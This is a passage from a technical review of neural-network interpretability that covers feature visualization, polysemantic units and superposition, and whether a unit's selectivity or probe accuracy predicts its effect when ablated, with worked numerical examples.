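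The squares had a fixed size, so they could not always isolate the part of the image that mattered, and this may have hidden a small advantage for visualizations. But if visualizations separated causes from correlates as well as their supporters hoped, people should have done clearly better with them than with photos.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the easier task, choosing between two whole photos, on nine image models. The models had between 7 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. Neither more parameters nor more data made units easier to understand, and photos were more helpful than visualizations wherever the study compared the two.

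The researchers then made the task slightly harder by choosing photos from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. People's accuracy fell almost to chance when their references were visualizations, and it also fell sharply when they were real photos. Learning about a unit's strongest responses had done little to help people predict slightly weaker ones.

### Visualizations as a source of ideas

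Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and combined it with photos. One of their images showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images at once, adding a term to the objective that pushed the images to differ. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so they revised the guess to fur texture. Photos from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

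This is a good use of the method because the visualization suggested a hypothesis that the photos could have contradicted. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualizations to explore, not to confirm, and always alongside other evidence. But showing people both kinds of image does not replace a test. In the experiment with covered photos, people who saw five photos and four visualizations scored 67%, the same as people who saw only photos.

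*Probing the Probes* (2025) uses optimised images to explore directions fitted to detect a concept such as "boat" or "horse". Images for directions fitted to whole photos contained more water around boats and more grass around horses than images for directions fitted with the object's outline marked. The images helped to reveal this unwanted correlation, which also appeared in the strongest real examples. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends feature visualization to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It reports structure that neither dataset examples nor steering (raising or lowering a unit while the model runs) had revealed.

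### More natural images

Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 has tried to make the images more natural. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of chosen real images, instead of maximising the activation. Matching the distribution discourages repetition, because a pattern that fills the whole image would produce too many high activations.

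The images are much easier to recognise. The researchers made visualizations for the classes of ResNet-50 and gave them to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP chose the right class for 67% of them, 7% of images made by a method like that of Olah and colleagues, and 69% of real photos. In a study, 58 people also rated the new images higher and described them more accurately. The method still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

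An image can be recognisable without being informative about a unit. For a unit inside the network, the method uses the image patches that excite it most as references, so it can miss whatever those patches leave out. Görgün and colleagues try to exclude features that merely accompany the cause by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Grass, for example, should then count for little in the image for a unit that detects beaks. The images would probably also do better on the check by Geirhos and colleagues, but partly because the method fits them to the activations of photos.

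Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the conflict between natural and strongly activating images as a trade-off. Instead of looking for one best image, they draw samples from a distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation and β sets how much the activation counts. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary images. Suppose that one natural image in a thousand gives an activation of 10 and the rest give 0. At β = 0.5 the activating images make up about 13% of the samples, and at β = 1 about 96%.

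The researchers proved that, for a given average activation, no distribution is closer to natural images than this one, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Keeping only images above a certain activation can at best equal it. Samples can also show more of a unit's range than a single activation peak does.

Zhou and colleagues generate the samples with a diffusion model guided directly by the activations of learned features in DINOv3, a recent vision model. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a less direct method, which optimises a text prompt until a diffusion model produces images that excite the chosen neurons. Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt may not capture everything that excites a unit. Their method avoids the prompt but still depends on a generator, which could add details that don't excite the unit, such as a lawn.

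## Why does one unit respond to unrelated things?

Some units, called polysemantic units, respond strongly to several things with no obvious connection. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that Geirhos and colleagues tested, one unit responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The unit seems to respond to each of these separately, rather than to some subtle property that cats and cars share, a possibility that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) considered. The optimised images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

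Language models have such units too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). Such neurons may be common. An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites an attempt to describe all of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2, using the larger model GPT-4 to write the descriptions. A short description accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. The other 98% aren't necessarily polysemantic, because some may follow no pattern at all and some may just have been described badly.

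Polysemantic units make it hard to work out what a network does from its weights. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the weight between them could matter for any of the 25 pairs of meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that nobody can consider these pairs separately, because they all share one weight.

### More features than units

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a floppy ear. If two features have directions at right angles, the network can read either one without picking up the other. But a layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. A third feature's direction must overlap with at least one of them, which causes interference,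 meaning that reading one feature also picks up some of another.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer units and then recover the list. Each feature was 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computed

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the list of features, h is the activations of the units, and x′ is the recovered list. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of the activations with each direction, and b adds a constant to each result. Training minimised the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

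With five features and two units, the network stored more features when they were sparser, meaning more rarely present. When all five were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had units, however sparse the features were.

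Storing another feature lowers the error on that feature but adds interference with the others. The ReLU removes some of this interference, because when two features' directions are more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is negative and the ReLU turns the unwanted reading into 0. The remaining interference matters most when several features occur together, which is rare if the features are sparse. Many features of real data probably are sparse. For example, most positions in a photo don't contain a dog's head.

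In a simplified version of the model, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) derives which features get their own dimension, which share one and which the network drops. Very important features can have their own dimension, which might explain why some units in real networks seem to have a single meaning.

Elhage and colleagues chose the features of their toy networks, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a real network. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Olah and colleagues found a suggestive case in InceptionV1, where a unit in one layer detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such unit and instead spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. The network thus mixes cars and dogs after already separating them, which would make sense if it were saving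 units. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually tell which one is present.

### Three features in two units

For three equally important and equally sparse features in two units, the best arrangement is a triangle, according to Elhage and colleagues. The directions are

feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.866)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.866)

The first number in each pair is the weight on unit 1, and the second is the weight on unit 2. A feature that is on adds its direction to the activations. These two units have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

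When feature 2 alone is on, the activations are −0.5 and 0.866, and the readings are

feature 1: ReLU(1 × −0.5 + 0 × 0.866) = ReLU(−0.5) = 0

feature 2: ReLU(−0.5 × −0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866) = ReLU(0.25 + 0.75) = 1

feature 3: ReLU(−0.5 × −0.5 − 0.866 × 0.866) = ReLU(0.25 − 0.75) = 0

All three readings are right, and the same is true when only feature 1 or only feature 3 is on. The arrangement fails when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both on, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all three are on, the directions cancel and both activations are 0. No method of reading could then distinguish this input from one with no features on.

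Whether sharing units this way reduces error depends on how often features are on together. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others. If a network gave features 1 and 2 a unit each and always read feature 3 as 0, its squared error, summed over the three features, would average p. The triangle's error averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³, which is lower whenever p is below about 0.46. If each feature is on in 1% of inputs, the error is 0.01 with separate units and about 0.00015 with the triangle, which is 66 times smaller.

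Now suppose a researcher ablates one of the units by setting it to 0. The table gives the readings for features 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Feature that is on | Activations | Both units intact | Unit 1 set to 0 | Unit 2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.866 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.5, −0.866 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

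Without unit 2, the readings are the same whether feature 2 or feature 3 is on. The ablation has blurred the two features together.

A researcher looking at unit 2's strongest examples would name it after feature 2, which activates it most. But removing the unit leaves a quarter of the reading of feature 2 and creates a false reading of feature 3. If the unit only detected feature 2, removing it would eliminate that reading and leave the others unchanged. The unit also matters when feature 3 is on, although its activation is then at its lowest. We could say that the unit distinguishes feature 2 from feature 3, but that description involves two features, and in a real layer many more might share the unit.

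Unit 1 has a milder form of the same problem. Its strongest examples all show feature 1, and removing the unit erases feature 1. But removing the unit also lowers the readings of features 2 and 3 from 1 to 0.75. The label "feature 1" is correct, but it covers only one of the unit's roles.

The effect of a unit also depends on the activations of the other units, so it can't be predicted from the unit's own activation alone. When only feature 2 is on, ablating unit 2 lowers the reading of feature 2 by 0.75 and raises that of feature 3 by 0.25. When features 1 and 2 are both on, the activation of unit 2 is still 0.866, but that of unit 1 is 0.5 instead of −0.5. Ablating unit 2 then lowers the reading of feature 2 by 0.5 and leaves that of feature 3 at 0.

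No single unit holds feature 2. Its reading of 1 is the sum of 0.75 from unit 2 and 0.25 from unit 1. In a layer with thousands of units, a concept could have a small weight on hundreds of them. A researcher looking for "the car unit" in the InceptionV1 layer after the car detector would find dog units that each carry a little of the car feature.

### Other causes of polysemantic units

Polysemantic units can arise without superposition, so finding one does not prove superposition. For example, two features in two units can lie along (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), which are the unit axes rotated by 45 degrees. Each unit then has a weight on both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are still at right angles. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features and not by how the units respond. Rotating the directions back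 gives each of the two features its own unit, but no rotation can do this for three features in two units.

One might expect training to avoid such rotations, since the ReLU acts on each unit separately and so gives the network a reason to line features up with units. But some tasks call for mixtures. The Alignment Forum post gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers, x and y, using the identity

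xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

ReLU units can approximate each square, so some of them will respond to x + y. Someone who varied one number at a time would find that such a unit responds to both large x and large y, and might call it polysemantic. Yet the network has only two numbers to represent, and x + y may be the natural quantity for this task.

Two features can also end up on the same unit by chance because of the network's random starting weights, and training can strengthen the overlap. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that this can happen even when there are enough units for every feature to have its own. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also mentions the possibility that noise during training, such as randomly switching units off, favours redundant copies of features, which end up sharing units.

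Bricken and colleagues found a further cause when they tried to prevent superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and inputs come in four equally common types, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the next word perfectly for A but has to guess among three words for B, C and D. Its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model therefore does better with a polysemantic neuron, even though it stores nothing in overlapping directions.

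Sometimes the things that activate a unit only seem unrelated. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post, a reader imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic. Similarly, many of the same neurons in a language model respond to "bank" whether it means a lender or the side of a river, and standard measures count these neurons as evidence of superposition. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), most of them respond to the word itself, and only a small remainder involves two meanings sharing a neuron.

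Other measures probably overstate the problem too. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most strongly activated for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the top neurons for positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset overlapped by more than 60%. But some overlap would occur by chance, and a neuron that responds to both kinds of review may simply respond to writing about films.

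According to the Alignment Forum post, superposition probably explains a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real networks, which seems plausible given the car feature. But Shi and colleagues report that nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

### Are single neurons the right thing to explain?

Bricken and colleagues argue that the neuron is the natural unit of a network's computation but not of human understanding. If superposition is widespread, better labels for the units would not solve this problem. Describing the triangle in terms of directions takes only three statements, one for each feature, while describing either unit requires listing several features and explaining how they interact. The evidence from BERT also supports looking beyond neurons, because the inputs that most strongly activated its neurons showed clear patterns no more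 often than those that most strongly activated random directions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the move away from neurons as the current consensus among researchers who try to reverse-engineer networks.

The best argument for studying neurons is that they are part of the network's architecture, so researchers don't have to estimate where they are. The network also applies its ReLU or similar function to each neuron separately, so much of the computation happens there. Researchers do have to estimate directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Joshi and colleagues point out that even if the resulting features make sense to people, another dictionary might describe the same activations equally well. The features can also be polysemantic, which *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity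 Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes to underlying features that often occur together.

Arora and colleagues found that a language model's computation can be described with as few neurons as learned directions. This is also strong evidence that researchers can trace a computation without first replacing the neurons. But it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. In the triangle, unit 1 alone explains everything the network does when only feature 1 is on, yet it is also involved in reading the other two features. A small set of neurons can therefore explain well what happens on one set of prompts, even if the names we give those neurons would be wrong elsewhere.

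Intervening on a direction instead of a single unit can still affect other features. Suppose that only feature 1 is on in the triangle, and a researcher removes all activity along the direction of feature 2. The activations change from 1 and 0 to 0.75 and 0.433, and the reading of feature 1 falls from 1 to 0.75, even though feature 2 was never on. Subtracting only the ReLU's output for feature 2, which is 0 here, would avoid this change, but in a real network the researcher would first have to know the correct directions and how the network reads them.

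A network may not use a direction that someone can read. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that, in suitable random networks, one can read off whether any two input features are both present, even though the networks haven't been trained to use this information. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) goes further and argues that treating features as directions can give only a partial understanding of a nonlinear network. In InceptionV1, scaling all the activations in one layer changed what later layers represented. If a direction stood for a concept and the size of the activation only for how strongly the concept was present, scaling should have changed only the strength.

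Some researchers still treat the neuron as the unit of analysis but give it several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the inputs that activate a neuron into groups by meaning and describes each group. These descriptions predict the neuron's activations much better than a single description written in one pass. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) splits a polysemantic neuron in an image network by finding the different circuits, or sets of connected units, that produce its responses. This seems a sensible compromise for units that have a few separate roles. But even a complete list of the inputs that excite a unit can leave out what the unit does. For unit 2 in the triangle, the list would contain only feature 2, and would not show that removing the unit also destroys the network's ability to recognise feature 3.

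## If a unit's activity predicts a label, does the network need the unit for that label?

Researchers can use a labelled dataset to score how closely a unit's activation follows a label, instead of judging by eye what the examples that activate it most have in common. A high score describes only what the unit responds to or encodes. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about how well such scores predict the effect of removing the unit.

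### Scoring the match between a unit and a label

The selectivity index compares a unit's average activation for one class of images with its average for all the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's mean activation for the class with the highest mean, and r is its mean activation for all the other classes. For a ReLU unit, the index runs from 0, when every class has the same mean, to 1, when only one class activates the unit.

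It is easy to read too much into the index, because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations or the number of other classes. Means of 10 and 1 give the same selectivity (0.82) as means of 0.1 and 0.01. A selectivity of 0.9 means that the top class has 19 times the average activation of the rest, but if there are 1,000 classes of equal size, the other 999 still supply 98% of the unit's total activation.

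An overlap score matches units to things within a picture, such as lamps or the colour red. It needs photos in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept. Researchers mark the pixels where the unit is active and calculate

overlap = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one area

Network Dissection, a widely used method based on this score, counts a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap is above 0.04. This is a low threshold. If the concept and the active area each cover 100 pixels, 8 shared pixels are enough, because 8 divided by the 192 pixels they cover together is about 0.042.

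Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several such scores on the same units in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* and found that the scores often gave conflicting results. One unit in GoogLeNet had the highest overlap with buses of any unit in the network, but none of the 60 examples that activated it most strongly showed a bus. Its mean activation was 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for everything else, and dividing the difference by the sum (49.7/95.3) gives a selectivity for buses of 0.52.

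A unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier, looked much more convincing. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies, and its selectivity was 0.92. Earlier work had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images shared an object, and this unit was well above that standard. Gale and colleagues then counted its hits and false alarms. With the threshold set just below the top 60 images, the unit had almost no false alarms, but it detected only 59 of the 1,241 butterflies. A lower threshold catches more butterflies but also lets in many more images of other things. The researchers then found each unit's best threshold, where the share of the class it accepts most exceeds the share of other images it accepts. For every unit they tested, at least 96% of the images above that threshold came from other classes.

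This test is strict because each class is rare. Among the 721,536 images in the study, a detector that accepted every monarch butterfly and 5% of the other images would make about 36,000 errors, which would be 97% of the images it accepted. So the unit may still carry a lot of information about monarchs. Gale and colleagues think it responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes, and they concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology.

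AlexNet did not need the unit to recognise 72 of the butterfly images in the study. Gale and colleagues used only images that AlexNet had classified correctly, and the unit's activation was already exactly 0 on those 72, so ablating it to 0 would have changed nothing.

### Removing selective units

Morcos and colleagues set units to 0 one at a time and measured how much the network's error on new images increased. If networks relied most on their selective units, removing those units should have increased the error most. The researchers compared each unit's selectivity with the increase in error using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the units in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

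In a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units was no more damaging than removing other units. The results were similar when the researchers replaced selectivity with mutual information, which also detects units that carry a little information about many classes.

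The figure of −0.428 came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relation. Selectivity rises with depth while the damage from removing a unit falls, so pooling units from different layers can make selectivity look harmful even if it makes no difference within a layer. It is safer to conclude that a unit's selectivity is almost no help in predicting how much the unit matters to overall performance. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or the images that excite a unit most, may be misleading. They also noted that the result may not hold for simpler features, because they measured selectivity only for whole classes.

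Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They used a version of AlexNet that sorts photos into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15.

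This is hard to see in the overall loss because that is an average over all 365 classes. Each class counts equally, since each has 200 test images.

| Classes | Loss in class accuracy (points) | Contribution to the overall loss (points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth hostel | 23 | 23/365 = 0.063 | 46 |
| Bedroom | 15 | 15/365 = 0.041 | 30 |
| The other 363 | about 0.1 on average | about 0.1 | about 70 |
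| All 365 | 0.2 on average | 0.2 | about 146 |

Two of the 365 classes account for about half of the net loss. In another case, removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. If accuracy on every other class had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 50/365, or 0.14 points. A unit could be essential for one class and still look useless in the kind of test Morcos and colleagues ran.

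More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of that is chance, because the largest of 365 drops would look big even if the damage were random. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, which hurt the worst-hit class less than removing single units did. They then removed units cumulatively, at each step choosing the one whose removal hurt a given class most. Removing the first five lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

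The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. A difference between the networks may also matter. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made single units less important to particular classes. Morcos and colleagues' convolutional networks generally used it, but the AlexNet with the bed unit did not.

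Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be hurt most by removing a unit, based on the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On units from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time, or 39% when it used overlap scores instead. Random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time, so what a unit responds to is a very good clue to what it does, although the classifier was still wrong for most units. Some of those errors were probably near misses, since removing even the bed unit hurt recognition of youth hostels more than recognition of bedrooms.

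### Training networks without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected to relying on ablation at all. Removing a unit from a finished network shows what that network does without it, but not whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. It can also miss a property that several units share. They instead changed the training, which normally minimises a measure of classification error, so that it minimised

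classification error − α · (mean selectivity)

The mean is taken over the units in each layer and then over the layers. If α is −1 and the mean selectivity is 0.35, the second term adds 0.35 to the total, and training can reduce the total by making the units less selective. A positive α rewards selectivity instead.

They tried this on ResNet18, a medium-sized image classifier, with a reduced version of ImageNet. Without the penalty, mean selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and it fell steadily only below 0.10. A second network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost about 2 points of accuracy when the penalty cut its selectivity by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at the strongest it reduced ResNet18's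 accuracy to about 25%.

A penalty on the selectivity of single units could move that selectivity into directions that combine several units. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective directions they could find. In all but the last two convolutional layers, these directions also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved from units to directions. In the last two, the most selective directions stayed about as selective as before, which is unsurprising because the network has to separate the classes to produce its output.

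The experiment shows that a classifier can work well, sometimes better, with few selective units. It doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of the selective units it has, so the bedroom result still holds for the network in which Zhou and colleagues found it.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known selective unit in a language model comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a model with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training data had no sentiment labels, but one unit tracked whether a review was positive. Using only whether that unit's activation was above a threshold, they classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They took this to mean that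 the unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

The researchers also fixed the unit's value while the model wrote new reviews. At 1, the model wrote praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it wrote complaints, though sometimes with praise mixed in. This is evidence about what the unit does, because changing its value changed the output as one would expect from its name. The evidence is fairly informal, since they printed samples and did not report how often the change worked.

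Donnelly and Roegiest later tested how much classification accuracy depended on the sentiment neuron. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, they trained classifiers on the same model's activations, with and without that neuron, for four collections of reviews. The table gives the percentage of reviews classified correctly.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
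|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the neuron never reduced performance by more than 0.7 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the first collection, each using 100 random units, and most of them outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. So the inference from the 2017 result was mistaken. One unit can predict sentiment nearly as well as the whole layer without containing any information that the other units lack.

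Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the inputs of a separate classifier, then retrained that classifier on the remaining inputs. They never ran the language model itself without the neuron, although Leavitt and Morcos cite the experiment as an ablation of the language model, as do Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) in *Much Easier Said Than Done*. The result shows that other neurons also encode sentiment, but not whether the model would write less coherent complaints without this one. Fixing the neuron at 1 or −1 shows that it can push the text in one direction, but not that the model depends on it.

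The activations also encode something narrower than the sentiment of the whole review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test example in the first collection, the accuracy of the classifier with all units fell from 92% to 52%. The classifier used the model's state after the last character, which depends heavily on the most recent words. Averaging the activations over the whole text largely fixed this, but somewhat reduced accuracy on the shorter reviews without the added word.

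### Probing single neurons

The classifiers that Donnelly and Roegiest trained are probes. The most common type, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and predicts a label from the sum. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) used such classifiers to find important neurons in language and translation models, assuming that a neuron with a larger weight matters more. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) warned that a network does not necessarily use the information a classifier finds in it.

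Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested that warning on single neurons. They used a multilingual version of BERT, which represents each word by 768 numbers per layer, and looked for the neurons that encode grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. They ranked the neurons in three ways:

- by the size of their weights in a linear probe
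- by how much each one improved a different probe, which assumes that activations follow a bell curve
- by the difference between a neuron's average activations for the two values of the property, such as past and present, with no probe at all

The researchers first trained a probe on only the top-ranked neurons and measured its accuracy, as is usual. That accuracy depended on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one type of probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other type did with its own best ranking. The bell-curve probe was often the more accurate, but it was also better at learning labels that the researchers had attached to words at random, so part of its accuracy came from memorising words.

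Next they changed the neurons and looked at what the model did. BERT normally reproduces the words it receives, so a change has succeeded if the model gives the same word with a different value of the property, such as "slept" for "sleeps". Setting neurons to 0 was surprisingly ineffective. In most cases the researchers could ablate about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in later layers, without affecting the output. They then tried shifting each neuron instead:

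new activation = old activation + c · (average for the other value − average for the current value)

c is largest for the top-ranked neuron. In a test on Spanish gender, both methods changed the same 50 neurons in layer 2. Setting these neurons to 0 (ablation) made the model produce the wrong word 1% of the time, and never the right word with the wrong gender. Shifting them made it produce the wrong word 49% of the time, and in 37% of all cases only the gender was wrong. Using ablation alone would have led to the conclusion that these neurons have no effect on gender.

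The bell-curve ranking had been the best for probing with a few neurons, but it was usually worse than the other two at finding neurons that changed the property when shifted. The simple difference in averages usually did worse than the others at probing but better in this test. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a network encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

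I would trust the general conclusion more than the finding that the third ranking works best. The shift moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and the third ranking picks the neurons with the largest differences. It therefore produces the largest shift for a given number of neurons, which would help it even if its neurons were no more important than those the other rankings pick. The shifts are also large: c goes up to 8, so the top neuron can move by eight times the difference between its averages for, say, masculine and feminine words.

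### Groups of units

Hayne and colleagues compared probing with ablation in four image classifiers, using groups of units instead of single ones. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 groups of equal size by selectivity, measured as a difference between averages, and by overall activity. They trained a probe on each group to recognise the class, then set the whole group to 0 and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

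Probes predicted the class well both from groups of units that respond more to it than to other images and from groups that respond less to it. Ablation identified a much smaller set of units as important. Removing the group that was both the most selective and the most active usually did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, removing that group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of labels for photos of bookcases. This helps explain the weak results for single units, because selectivity alone doesn't distinguish very active units from those that contribute almost nothing to the next layer.

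But the comparison is biased against units that respond less to the class than to other images. Unit k in the small dog network encodes dogs perfectly because it is active only when there is no dog. Setting k to 0 changes nothing on dog photos, where it is already 0, but gives every other photo a dog score of 1. Hayne and colleagues measured the damage only on images of the class in question, so their test would have counted k as irrelevant to recognising dogs. Some of the units they describe as encoding a class without contributing to it may, like k, prevent the network from detecting the class in images that don't contain it.

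### Ranking the same units both ways

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of evidence comes from Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* They gave five recent language models a short record with a website's name and its IP address (the number that identifies it on the internet) and asked them to copy out one of the two. They first found the attention heads that mattered for this task. An attention head is a part of a language model that carries information from one position in the text to another and outputs a list of numbers. The paper calls each number a neuron, although these are not neurons in the usual sense.

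They ranked the units in these heads twice. One ranking used ablation, setting a unit to 0 and measuring how much less likely the correct answer became. The other used information gain, which needs no intervention:

information gain = H(Y) − Σ P(b) · H(Y | b)

Y is the label, in this case whether the prompt asks about the record or is an ordinary arithmetic question. H is the uncertainty about the label, and b is one of eight ranges into which the unit's activation can fall. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit. A unit whose activation fully determines the label removes all of that uncertainty, so its gain is 1 bit. The gain is 0 if the activation is unrelated to the label.

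The two rankings agreed on the top unit in only one of the five models. Kadir and colleagues also built a detector for such prompts from the single unit that mattered most in the ablations. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random prompt of the right kind above a random one of the wrong kind, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then tested it, without retraining, on records from another source.

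| Model | Top unit in the two rankings | Detector score, original source | Detector score, new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same unit | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different unit | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different unit | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different unit | 0.969 | 0.463 |

A unit can also matter to the output without predicting the label. In Qwen3-8B, the unit with the largest effect in the ablations predicted the label no better than a typical random unit. In Qwen3.5-4B, both rankings chose the same unit and the detector was perfect, but its score dropped almost to guessing on the new source. In three models the detector did worse than guessing. Detectors that used all of the selected heads scored at least 0.971 on the same data, which suggests that the information was still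 there but spread over many units.

Comparing only the top unit of each ranking is a strict test, because two very similar rankings can have different top units. The label used for the information gain ranking also only loosely matches the task. Prompts about the record differ from arithmetic questions in many ways, so a unit that responds to any text containing an IP address could score well without helping to copy the address. Even so, a researcher who had used information gain to find "the unit that retrieves the address" would have picked a different unit from the one ranked first by ablation in four of the five models.

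### Units that respond to faces

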